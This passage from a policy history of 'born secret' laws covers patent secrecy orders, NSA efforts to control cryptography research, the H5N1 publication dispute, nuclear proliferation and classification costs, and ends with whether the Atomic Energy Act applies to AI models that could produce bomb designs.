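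None of these companies refused to cooperate and then defended its refusal in court. The government's success with them is therefore much better evidence that companies will often accept secrecy as a condition of doing business than that the Act gives officials power over a company that refuses. The AEC's lawyers spent years and multiple drafts on the question of that power, and the commissioners still chose to negotiate with KMS.

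## Has this kind of control been tried outside nuclear science?

Since 1951 the government has been able to impose secrecy on any invention that someone tries to patent. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted power over private research on codes but had to settle for asking researchers to cooperate. Biologists faced a similar dispute in 2011 over two papers on bird flu. Congress did not make a whole subject secret by definition in any of these cases.

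### Secrecy orders on patents

In 1917 Congress first allowed the government to keep patent applications secret, but only in wartime. It revived and widened the power for the Second World War. Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that by 1951 a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the wartime authority and lift secrecy from the applications still under it. Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act to prevent that.

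Suppose an engineer with no government contract applies for a patent on a new kind of antenna. Patent Office staff compare her application with lists of sensitive subjects from the defense agencies, and show it to the agencies if it matches. If, in an agency's opinion, disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner of Patents must issue a secrecy order. The office can point out that someone has already published the invention, but it cannot refuse to issue the order.

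A secrecy order blocks an inventor's patent and forbids her to describe the invention to anyone who does not already know of it. If she disobeys, she risks two years in prison, a $10,000 fine and the loss of her application. The order lasts a year, but the agency that requested it can renew it indefinitely. She can petition for its removal and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, though she may not know why the agency wanted the order. Only three appeals reached the Commerce Department between 1958 and 1980, and in each case the order was lifted before the Secretary ruled.

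She is also unlikely to see the danger in advance, because the lists are secret. The most recent public one dates from 1971. Nestor found that it included chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable boats.

The House Committee on Government Operations counted 3,435 patent secrecy orders in force in the summer of 1951 and 6,149 at the end of 1958. For the next twenty years the total stayed between about 4,100 and 5,100. President Truman had declared a national emergency in December 1950, and under the Invention Secrecy Act an order issued during an emergency needed no annual renewal. The emergency formally lasted until 1978, so for 27 years nobody had to reconsider old orders. For example, the Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile in September 1970, but the order on its patent application stayed in force until February 1975.

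More invention secrecy orders are in force now than in 1958. Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40. An online discussion, *Your patent sucks*, gives an unofficial figure of 6,543 for fiscal 2025.

Few of these orders go to people like the engineer. Most cover inventions by government employees or contractors, who often mark their applications as classified before filing them. In fiscal 1979 the office received 107,409 applications and issued 243 orders, only 43 of them on applications without such markings. From fiscal 2020 through 2024, new orders on private inventors ranged from 29 a year in 2021 to none in 2024.

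This helps explain why the law has rarely been tested in court. The House committee found in 1980 that no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate or whether the Act was consistent with the First Amendment, and that no one had been prosecuted for violating an order. Nestor argues that the orders may be unconstitutional prior restraints, but that they are rarely challenged because private inventors receive so few of them.

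The Act promises compensation, but the committee called this "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders that the armed services had requested. Large companies sometimes did well. International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million in 1961 for past use of a radar invention, plus annual license fees. But David Pelton Moore, a patent attorney who invented a rubber-based explosive, told the committee that a secrecy order in 1956 ended the United Mine Workers' interest in financing production. The order lasted about a year.

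An inventor can avoid all this by not applying for a patent. The antenna engineer can publish her design in a journal without committing a crime, unless another law forbids it. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Act treats a bomb design as Restricted Data whether or not its author wants a patent. Nestor thinks this gap in patent secrecy has widened since 2013, when a change in patent law made it easier to disclose an invention, particularly abroad, and still patent it afterwards. The invention may therefore already be public by the time an agency asks for secrecy.

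Congress never explained why it wanted invention secrecy in peacetime. According to the House committee, Congress postponed that question in 1951 by relying on Truman's national emergency. It probably did not need a "born secret" category, because patent applicants bring their inventions to the government themselves. It would also have struggled to define one, because a list that runs from nerve gas to inflatable boats has no common subject except possible military use, whereas the Atomic Energy Act names three related subjects.

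### The dispute over codes

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on cryptography, the science of codes. The NSA intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects American ones. When university researchers took up the subject, the NSA feared that their papers would help other countries adopt codes it could not break, or reveal methods that American codes relied on.

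The researchers made rapid progress. One advance was public-key cryptography, in which anyone can use a published key to lock a message, but only the holder of a second, private key can unlock it. In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, received a letter warning that members due to present papers on cryptography might be breaking the law on arms exports. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) names Martin Hellman of Stanford, a pioneer of public-key cryptography, among the researchers concerned.

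The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The society held its symposium anyway. Mitchel Wallerstein, a consultant to the National Academy of Sciences (not the historian Alex Wellerstein), reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) that professors presented some of their graduate students' papers to make sure their universities would defend them. The government took no action. A Senate committee later accepted that Meyer had acted on his own.

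The following spring the NSA did use the law. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented a device for encrypting computer data, and a university foundation had applied for a patent on it. On 21 April 1978 he received a secrecy order. The order required him to report the names of everyone to whom he had sent the work, but his department might have mailed his technical report to anybody who asked. He worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked it. Newspapers covered the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June.

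At about the same time, Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors received a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Nicolai accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The order lasted until October, and the inventors got their patent in 1980.

The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the order on Davida a bureaucratic mistake by middle managers, because the material was already in print. He made the decision on Nicolai's order himself. His reviewers had disagreed about the scrambler, and he said that when uncertain, "we should err on the side of national security." By contrast, the Department of Energy's current rule for Restricted Data bars officials from classifying new information if they have significant doubt.

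Inman then required a board of senior officials to approve any request for an order. By 1980 the NSA had only seven orders in force, six of them for inventions from the 1930s. The orders were never the agency's main protection, and the government had filed no patent applications for its most important code machines.

### Inman and the atomic model

Davida and Nicolai had come under the NSA's control only because they wanted patents, and Inman thought this left the government with too little power. In October 1978 he gave *Science* magazine the first press interview by any NSA director. The magazine reported that the agency would like authority resembling the Atomic Energy Commission's power to classify the work of any American.

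In a speech the following January, Inman set conditions for any new restrictions. The restrictions he described would have covered private work, as the Atomic Energy Act does, but differed from the Act in almost every other respect.

| | Atomic Energy Act | Inman's conditions in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "All data" on three broad subjects | A "central core" of critical information on codes |
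| Starting point | Secret until officials release it | Open unless the government justifies a restriction |
| Courts | Government may ask for an injunction | Government must get a court's approval, perhaps from a special court |
| Compensation | None for secrecy alone | Full and prompt payment for economic losses |

Inman wanted a way to stop a few dangerous papers, whoever wrote them, and was willing to argue each case before a judge, so he was not asking for a born secret law in the usual sense. In May 1980 the NSA still treated the atomic law as its model, telling a group of academics that it hoped to explore an "analogous" system, though by then it preferred a voluntary one.

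The government's existing arms export rules covered technical data on encryption as well as encryption machines, and could be read to require a license to publish that data. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had advised the president's science adviser that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on ideas that private scientists had developed. The office thought a narrower requirement to submit papers before publication might survive if it had precise guidelines and proper safeguards. The closest precedent it found was the Atomic Energy Act, whose controls no one had yet challenged under the First Amendment. Inman disagreed with the opinion, and the public did not see it until the House committee released it in 1980.

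At the committee's hearings, Davida raised the practical objection that theory and application are often almost the same in computer science, because anyone with a microprocessor can quickly turn an abstract procedure into a working encryption machine. A witness had made the same objection to Senator McMahon's 1945 bill, which relied on separating atomic science from technique. But a country that has read a theoretical paper on bombs still needs plutonium and a large industry to build one, while someone who has read a paper on codes has much less left to do. The NSA therefore had a stronger motive to control theory, and controlling it would have done more damage to research.

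Hellman questioned whether secrecy would protect the country at all. He argued that the United States, as the most computerized nation in the world, had the most to lose from weak civilian codes. Foreign governments were improving their codes anyway. His argument had no close equivalent in the debate on bomb designs, because private citizens had no need for a hydrogen bomb, whereas banks and telephone users needed good encryption for their own protection.

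### Voluntary review

In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included Davida and the NSA's general counsel. None of the academics received a security clearance, so the NSA asked them to trust that the danger was real. The group adopted this as a working assumption and voted seven to one to consider some form of restraint before publication.

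The Public Cryptography Study Group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was needed. It recommended a voluntary system instead, and its recommendations appeared in a computing journal as Denning's *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (1981). Authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would reply promptly with any changes it wanted and explain them as far as it could. An author who objected could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors who took part could still ignore the advice.

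Davida voted against the plan. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge with a direct use, and feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the new procedure. It raised concerns about two and reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. Wallerstein estimates that the field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so a good share of researchers must have cooperated. The results don't show whether the system could stop an important paper, because an author who expected trouble could choose not to submit it for review. The NSA saw this weakness and worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and that the journals were considering papers while it was still reading them.

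A later law review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, declared that the system had failed and called for legislation. That verdict is fair if the system was meant to give the NSA anything like the power it had wanted in 1978, but too harsh if it was meant to settle quiet disagreements over particular papers.

The cryptography scheme resembled the one that Gregory Breit had run for fission papers in 1940, which also depended on authors' cooperation. Breit's reviewers were physicists who understood the danger and were at risk from a German bomb, whereas the cryptographers were dealing with an agency that could not tell them what it feared. Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy the arrangement, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, few troublesome papers, and one government agency that understood the work.

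The House committee found no "shred of evidence" that private ideas about codes were born classified, but warned that they might become so through regulations or private agreements if Congress did nothing. Congress did not legislate, and it gave no single explanation. The voluntary system gave it a reason to wait, and the Justice Department's advice suggested that a compulsory one would be hard to defend. Inman himself had told the committee that it would be "extraordinarily difficult to try to police ideas" and that a system would work only if researchers accepted it. As more businesses came to depend on encryption, the case for secrecy grew weaker. The government kept restricting exports of encryption, which led to the Bernstein litigation of the 1990s.

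### Research that the government pays for

The NSA also tried to influence cryptography through research grants. In 1977 two of its officials told the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over work on codes. The foundation had already looked into this and found no such directive. One of the officials said they would have to get a law passed.

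Three years later the NSA objected to open publication of research that Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest had proposed to the foundation, and offered to fund the work itself. Adleman said he would not take the NSA's money. The foundation gave him a grant in December 1980 on the condition that he report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the same wording, and the foundation negotiated a different version.

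Conditions like these let officials delay unclassified research. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences review recommended limiting such conditions. According to the National Academies, the review concluded that a policy of "security through secrecy" would chill science and eventually weaken American security.

President Reagan largely adopted this view in National Security Decision Directive 189, signed in September 1985. The directive covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to industrial development or proprietary research. Under the directive, these results should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires controls on government-funded fundamental research at a university or laboratory, the government must use classification. Agencies should decide whether classification is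 likely to be necessary before awarding a grant.

Under the directive, research is therefore open unless an official acts to classify it. The official must follow the ordinary classification rules, which forbid classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security. The directive makes an exception for restrictions that Congress has imposed by statute, so a university physicist with a federal grant is still subject to the Atomic Energy Act, and export control laws still apply to work outside the definition of fundamental research.

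Later administrations kept the policy. Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that it remained in effect, and the Defense Department told its offices to follow it in 2010. Newer rules on research security, which began with a presidential memorandum in January 2021, mostly require scientists to disclose their foreign ties rather than restrict what they publish. The directive appears to be still in force, but because it is only presidential policy, a president could withdraw it without asking Congress. It also does not protect research that the government has not funded.

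### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams with American government funding made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. The researchers wanted to know whether it could start a pandemic and which genetic changes health officials should watch for. Critics feared that someone could use the teams' papers to make the virus.

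Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce its recommendation, but the editors were willing to consider it if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them.

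Classification was a poor solution to the problem. The government had funded the experiments as open research, and under Reagan's directive it should have considered secrecy before funding them. One of the laboratories was in the Netherlands, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta. Many of the people who could best use the data were flu specialists in Asia, where the virus was circulating. They had no American security clearances, so a classified paper would have been hard for them to obtain.

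The board's alternative had a similar difficulty, because officials would have had to decide who should receive the missing details, send them across borders, and trust hundreds of recipients not to pass them on. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, and favored publishing the papers in full after a delay.

In March the board reviewed revised versions and supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revisions made the risks and benefits clearer, and members had also heard that the mutations might help with surveillance of the virus. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Dutch export law came closer to blocking publication than any American secrecy law did, because the Dutch government made Fouchier apply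 for an export license before he could send his final version to the journal. It granted the license.

That March the United States also adopted a policy for federally funded experiments with 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. If an agency could not reduce the risk in other ways, it could ask the researcher to leave out details voluntarily, classify the work in line with Reagan's directive, or stop paying for it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace a later version of the policy with stricter rules. His order mainly concerned which experiments scientists may do, and did not make their results secret.

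### Restricting biological data

Recent proposals focus on large datasets. A biologist can use an AI model trained on genetic sequences to predict how a change in a virus will affect its behavior, and the quality of the prediction depends partly on the training data. Some developers have already left data out of training. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, excluded viruses that infect humans and other animals from the training data for Evo 2, a model it released in 2025.

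In early 2026, researchers including Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed in *Science* that governments sort biological data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels". The name recalls the biosafety levels that set how carefully laboratories must handle pathogens. Most data would remain open. The higher levels would cover the small part most likely to help someone make a dangerous virus worse, such as measurements linking genetic changes to how easily a virus spreads. Legitimate researchers could still use those data, under controls that became stricter at each level.

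Like Restricted Data, such a system would restrict information because of its subject. But the biologists would make openness the default and require a reason for each restriction. They also want controlled access rather than a criminal ban on communication. Their proposal would work best for new data that a laboratory has not yet released. It could do little about the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses that scientists have been posting in public databases for decades.

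Those databases are one reason Congress has never made biological knowledge born secret. In 1946 nearly everything the Atomic Energy Act covered was already in the Army's files, and the government owned the only plants that could make the material for a bomb. The government had no comparable control over biology, and doctors, farmers and drug companies all over the world need to know how diseases spread, often within days. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress strengthened controls on who may possess the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, but it did not restrict published science about them.

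## Did the secrecy work, and what did it cost?

American secrecy kept many details of weapon design out of public view, but other countries still built bombs. It is harder to establish whether secrecy slowed them, because foreign scientists can work out the same details for themselves even when nothing leaks. There is better evidence that secrecy cost money, hindered research and hid some of the harm that weapons work did to people's health.

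### The next four countries

The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and four other countries followed within twenty years.

| Country | First test | What it learned from others |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | Spies in the Manhattan Project described the American plutonium bomb in detail |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war |
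| France | 13 February 1960 | Several French scientists had worked on the wartime allied project in Canada |
| China | 16 October 1964 | The Soviet Union gave training, equipment and technical advice until about 1960 |

The most damaging spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team. In 1945 he gave Soviet agents a description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. A common estimate is that spying saved the Soviet project a year or two. Soviet scientists still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium.

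Fuchs's treachery is little evidence of whether the Atomic Energy Act worked, because Congress passed the Act a year later. A law against publication would not have stopped him, because the project had given him access to what he stole. The Act did affect Britain by ending the wartime exchange of information. The British then had to develop their own bomb, helped by what their scientists remembered from Los Alamos.

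All four countries also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. Even before that, scientists in many places had thought of the basic idea. In *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, another chapter of his history, Quist lists six countries that set up groups to study the military use of uranium, from France in the spring of 1939 to Japan at the end of 1940, although the Soviet committee did not at first have a specifically military purpose. Two Soviet physicists reported in April 1939 that a chain reaction was possible, within weeks of the same finding in New York and Paris. Secrecy about basic physics could therefore have caused only a short delay.

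The hydrogen bomb is a better test of the Act, because the United States developed it after 1946. China exploded one in June 1967, less than three years after its first atomic test. France had a stronger scientific establishment but took more than eight years, succeeding in August 1968. The French delay suggests that keeping a design principle secret can hold back capable physicists. But China faced the same American secrecy and was much faster, so priorities and luck must have mattered a great deal too.

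### The Nth Country Experiment

After the French test, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", meaning whichever country might build a bomb next. In spring 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California set out to learn how far a new nuclear state could get with public information alone. The National Security Archive (2025), a private group that obtains and publishes government records, has collected the surviving documents.

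Livermore gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), they had little or no experience of nuclear physics. They could use the laboratory's computers but could read only unclassified material. Their weapon had to be powerful enough to matter militarily. The supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

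The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took almost three. The physicists had a complete design by the end of 1965 and revised it during 1966. In April 1967 the laboratory held a "hypothetical test" of the design. Dobson and Selden then toured government agencies, presenting their results in the style of a television news program.

After the participants' last briefing at Livermore, James Frank, a weapons designer who edited the experiment's final report, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The State Department described the design as "workable" in a notice. Many writers have since cited the experiment as proof that few secrets about basic bombs remained.

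Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, thought this claim unwarranted. He found that, in the published parts of the report, only the young physicists expected the design to work as planned. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and they seem to have thought the physicists too confident about the yield. Wellerstein guessed that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most, far less than the Hiroshima bomb.

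The records that the Archive published in 2025 weaken his objection somewhat, because they show that Frank told official audiences the experiment was a success. But the State Department official who wrote the notice had learned about the design from a briefing, so his praise and Frank's both came from the laboratory. Most of Eby and Germain's critique is still secret, so nobody outside the government can say more than that the design was probably good enough to worry a weapons expert.

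Even a complete success would have had limited implications. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had two decades of open literature on explosives and reactors that nobody had in 1946. They produced a design on paper, without having to make plutonium or shape explosives. They aimed at a weapon for a small country's armed forces, so the experiment shows little about terrorists, who might accept a cruder bomb. They saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

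Although the physicists used only public sources, the laboratory gave them security clearances because any design they produced would be Restricted Data. DOE has since released the report but removed most of its substance, including the list of published works the physicists read. The Archive thinks the reviewers removed too much from some of the records, but finds it hard to fault their decision to protect the design itself.

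### Material and know-how

Many specialists think that controlling bomb material has mattered more than controlling information. A government with a perfect design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. An appendix to the Nth Country report named plutonium as the major expense. It estimated that the necessary plants would typically cost $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. Inspectors can also measure stocks of uranium and plutonium, but they cannot check what foreign physicists have worked out.

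The distinction between nuclear material and information is not sharp, because methods of making the material are also information. Restricted Data includes these methods, and the spread of gas centrifuges shows that leaks can help more countries produce the material.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a company that helped develop centrifuges for the joint European enrichment program. Although the Dutch had classified their centrifuge research, Khan went home at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, and Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its bombs. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

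Secrecy failed with Khan, as it had with Fuchs, because he got his information through his job. But his customers needed more than drawings. His network also sold them parts and equipment, and Libya had still not built a working enrichment plant when it gave up its program in 2003. Frank had made a similar point about weapon design in his briefing on the Nth Country Experiment, saying that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts but that most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer. Engineers learn much of this by practice and often cannot write it down.

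R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, doubts that even controls on equipment can do much now. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines the basic centrifuge developed in the 1960s. Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). He argues that limited access to the technology restrained countries at first but stopped restraining them in the 1970s and 1980s, because industry everywhere had improved while the machine stayed the same. According to MIT News, he concluded that current controls would not have stopped past centrifuge programs.

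Kemp therefore wants governments to pay more attention to why countries want nuclear weapons. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* welcomed a debate about this but noted that American specialists had argued over supply controls since 1945 and that one article was unlikely to settle the matter. Kemp's evidence is strongest against the claim that secrecy can protect a simple machine forever. It doesn't show that secrecy was useless in the 1960s, when by his own account access to technology still made a difference. And most countries that could enrich uranium have not built a bomb.

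### How much delay did secrecy buy?

Defenders of secrecy can point to how few countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. Mark and Scher (2025), who consider a similar law for AI research in *Governing AI R&D*, add that no one has widely reported a terrorist group or other private organization possessing a nuclear weapon. They suggest that the success of Restricted Data "may be indirect".

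The small number of nuclear states is only indirect evidence that secrecy worked, because other measures also discouraged countries from building bombs. Over the same period, the United States promised to defend many allies that might otherwise have wanted their own. Most countries signed a treaty against acquiring nuclear weapons, inspectors watched civilian plants, and exporters restricted sales of equipment. Secrecy may have helped, but the number of nuclear states does not show how much.

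The best case for secrecy is that it can make nuclear weapons harder to build, even if it can't prevent countries from building them. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) concluded that a country no longer needed classified information to build a simple nuclear weapon, but that having it would still make the job significantly easier or the weapon more effective. Wellerstein explains that a designer's hardest problem is knowing whether a bomb will work, and that American and Soviet designers gained their confidence from a very large number of test explosions. A country without those results must run its own tests, which are expensive and easy to detect, or accept bulkier weapons that are less certain to work.

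Iraq offers some support for this view. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found a large secret weapons program in Iraq and serious violations of export rules, but no sign that the Iraqis knew much Restricted Data. The committee called this gratifying but thought it revealed little about the system as a whole. Iraq had still made considerable progress, apparently without the secrets, and nobody knows how much they would have sped it up.

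The same gap makes every estimate of delay uncertain. Historians cannot compare the actual world with one in which the United States published its designs. The governments whose programs might show the effect of secrecy keep their records closed. Successful secrecy may leave no trace, because a country that never finds a shortcut may not know it missed one. American officials also still withhold some of the best evidence, including the review of the Nth Country design.

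A delay also has to be useful, for example by giving diplomats time to negotiate a treaty or a government time to lose interest in the bomb. The Tolman Committee took a similar view in 1945, when it advised the Manhattan Project on what to release. Quist quotes its view that close control made sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but would weaken the United States "disastrously" over perhaps twenty.

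### What secrecy cost

The committee's warning concerned research. Scientists who cannot see one another's results repeat work and miss mistakes, so secrecy can hurt the country that imposes it. Quist gives an early example in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, failed to circulate a draft of the 1941 British study that found an atomic bomb feasible. Gregory Breit, who had organized the physicists' own censorship, was secretive about research on fast neutrons. Quist judges that the two men together probably delayed the American bomb significantly.

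Secrecy also leaves fewer people to check a result. A classified paper may reach only a few readers, none of them expert enough to find an error. In 1949 the AEC complained that many scientists would not join its projects because they expected to lose the right to publish. Quist weighs these losses against one reason to classify research, which is that an opponent has to repeat the same work. He cites a claim that America's lead in computers and microwave electronics grew after the government released its wartime research in those fields in 1946. A field with many commercial uses probably gains more from release than bomb design would.

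The damage to public health and trust is harder to defend. In April 1947 an AEC official ordered staff to classify any documents about experiments on humans that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. By then, government doctors had injected plutonium into hospital patients to see how the body handled it. In December 1949 the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State released radioactive iodine into the air to test methods for detecting Soviet production. People living nearby learned of it only in 1986. Quist thinks unnecessary secrecy about fallout from weapon tests probably did much to destroy public confidence in the AEC.

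Officials could also use secrecy against critics. A journalist recalls in the White House Chronicle that the congressional atomic energy committee used security clearances to keep other members of Congress and the press out of its business. He also says that James Schlesinger, who became AEC chairman in 1971, told him that more than half of the agency's classified documents shouldn't have been secret. That estimate comes from one man's memory of a private conversation, but it fits what later reviewers found.

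DOE put the direct cost of its secrecy system at almost $100 million a year in the mid-1990s, out of nearly $2.3 billion for the whole federal government. The National Research Council thought the indirect costs, such as lost productivity, were probably several times larger. Quist reports an estimate that information security can account for up to half the cost of a classified development project, though he warns that nobody has measured these costs well.

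If secrecy delayed even one hostile country's hydrogen bomb by a few years, it was well worth $100 million a year. That argument justifies protecting weapon designs and the methods of making bomb material, but not hiding a radiation release from the people who breathed it in. The system's likely benefits came from a small part of what it covered, and many of its worst harms came from keeping the rest secret.

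### The reforms of the 1990s

Officials had known for decades that they classified too much. In 1970 a Defense Department task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz concluded that the volume of classified scientific and technical information could fall by as much as 90 percent. That figure covered military technology generally, not only nuclear secrets. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy*, the task force thought the country might gain more than it lost from complete openness, but judged this impractical.

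The end of the Cold War gave reformers an opportunity. The Department of Energy (DOE)'s *Classification Policy Study* (1993) was the first fundamental review of nuclear weapons secrecy since the Act became law. On 7 December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced an Openness Initiative "to lift the veil of Cold War secrecy". DOE published a list of every American nuclear test and declared all information about the environmental and health effects of its work unclassified in principle.

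The words "in principle" mattered because reviewers still had to check each document for other secrets. By February 1995 DOE estimated that it held 280 million classified pages, including copies. The National Research Council noted that this was ten times the figure O'Leary had given fourteen months earlier. Reading them all by the usual methods would have taken almost 9,000 person-years. DOE was also still creating classified documents faster than it released old ones.

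The committee blamed incentives as well as volume. Officials can later release information they wrongly classified, but they may not be able to undo a wrongful release, so the safest choice is to keep everything secret. Access to secrets also brought staff prestige. In the National Academies' *Summary of Recommendations*, the committee urged DOE to build "high fences around narrow areas", guarding a few subjects very closely and opening most of the rest. It wanted anyone proposing to keep information secret to have to justify doing so, which would have reversed the Act's presumption of secrecy.

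It didn't recommend declassifying old bomb designs. Protecting them had been a low priority during the Cold War, because the Soviet Union already had its own. Now the main worry was less advanced countries and terrorists, for whom a design from the 1940s might be the most useful. The size of the American stockpile of bomb material, by contrast, had become less sensitive.

In 1995 O'Leary's Department of Energy (DOE) also began a wider review under Albert Narath, giving him twelve months to decide which information still needed protection. DOE adopted some of the reformers' ideas in its 1998 rule, including the ban on using classification to hide mistakes or lawbreaking. But it kept the Formerly Restricted Data category, which several studies had recommended abolishing.

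In March 1997, a commission on government secrecy created by Congress and chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described a widespread view inside the government that the system classified too much and still failed to protect the most important secrets. The commission's *Rethinking Classification* reported that 80 to 90 percent of DOE's classification decisions were based on the Atomic Energy Act. The commissioners concluded that only Congress could bring nuclear secrecy into line with the ordinary classification system. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, they also proposed that information should normally stay secret for no more than ten years, and for more than thirty only if an agency could show that its release would cause harm.

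Issues in Science and Technology's *Summer 1997 Update* (1997) reported that agencies were declassifying records faster than ever, and that new classification decisions had fallen to a record low of about three million a year. But Congress never passed the general law on secrecy that the commission wanted most. Tom Blanton, who had testified to the commission in the 1990s, told Congress in testimony published by the National Security Archive (2016) that most of its recommendations "never happened".

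Congress instead moved toward caution on nuclear records. In 1995 President Clinton had ordered agencies to release most historical files once they were 25 years old, and some members feared that Restricted Data would be released with them by accident. In October 1998 Congress required a plan to prevent this. Reviewers had to check such records page by page unless the files were highly unlikely to contain nuclear secrets. A law passed the next year extended the effort to records that agencies had already declassified. The Department of Energy's *Openness Policy* lists the resulting plan, dated March 2000. More than a decade after the 1998 law, the department's *Balancing National Security with Openess* still cited it as one reason for reviewing records before release.

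Careful review is expensive. Quist reports that in 1996 agencies put the cost of line-by-line review at a dollar or more a page. But most pages in Clinton's 1994 bulk release had cost a fraction of a cent each. Congress had some reason for caution, since the 1995 committee had also rejected the bulk methods proposed for DOE's files because they could too easily release a weapon secret by accident.

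## How far does US law already restrict dangerous AI models?

No American statute makes knowledge about AI secret by definition. The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to a model that can explain how to build a nuclear weapon, but no court has ruled on this. The Act does not cover models that are dangerous in other ways. In 2026 the government restricted some of those other models through export controls, private requests to companies, and a voluntary review whose rules it has not published.

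### Can a chatbot's answer be Restricted Data?

Suppose the student with her library books asks a chatbot to finish her bomb calculation, and it produces a workable design. That design fits the definition of Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson argue that the model's developer may then have communicated Restricted Data, even if the model drew only on public sources. They cite as precedent the *Progressive* case, in which the government objected to how Howard Morland had combined facts. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to find out what its model reveals.

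They also argue that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, might themselves be "born secret" if they contain nuclear information that the public can retrieve. If the developer can prevent the model from revealing that information, perhaps only the model's answers would be "born secret". A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter what reaches users. Filtering is extremely difficult once the company publishes the weights, because anyone can run a copy without the filter and the company cannot recall the copies.

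Zhang and Henderson suggest that only the weights "attributable to the nuclear information" might be secret. That would be hard to apply because a model's knowledge is usually spread across many weights that also serve other purposes. The government can black out one paragraph of a report, but to classify the nuclear part of a model, it would probably have to classify the whole model.

The argument is also weaker for a model that can work out a design than for one that has memorized it. Restricted Data is "data", and an ability to calculate is not obviously data. The university physicist who calculates how plutonium behaves may produce Restricted Data, but nobody would say that her education was already Restricted Data. Similarly, if a model can derive a bomb design from textbook physics, its answer could be Restricted Data under the Act's wording, but the case for calling its weights Restricted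 Data is weak.

### Who communicates, and what must they know?

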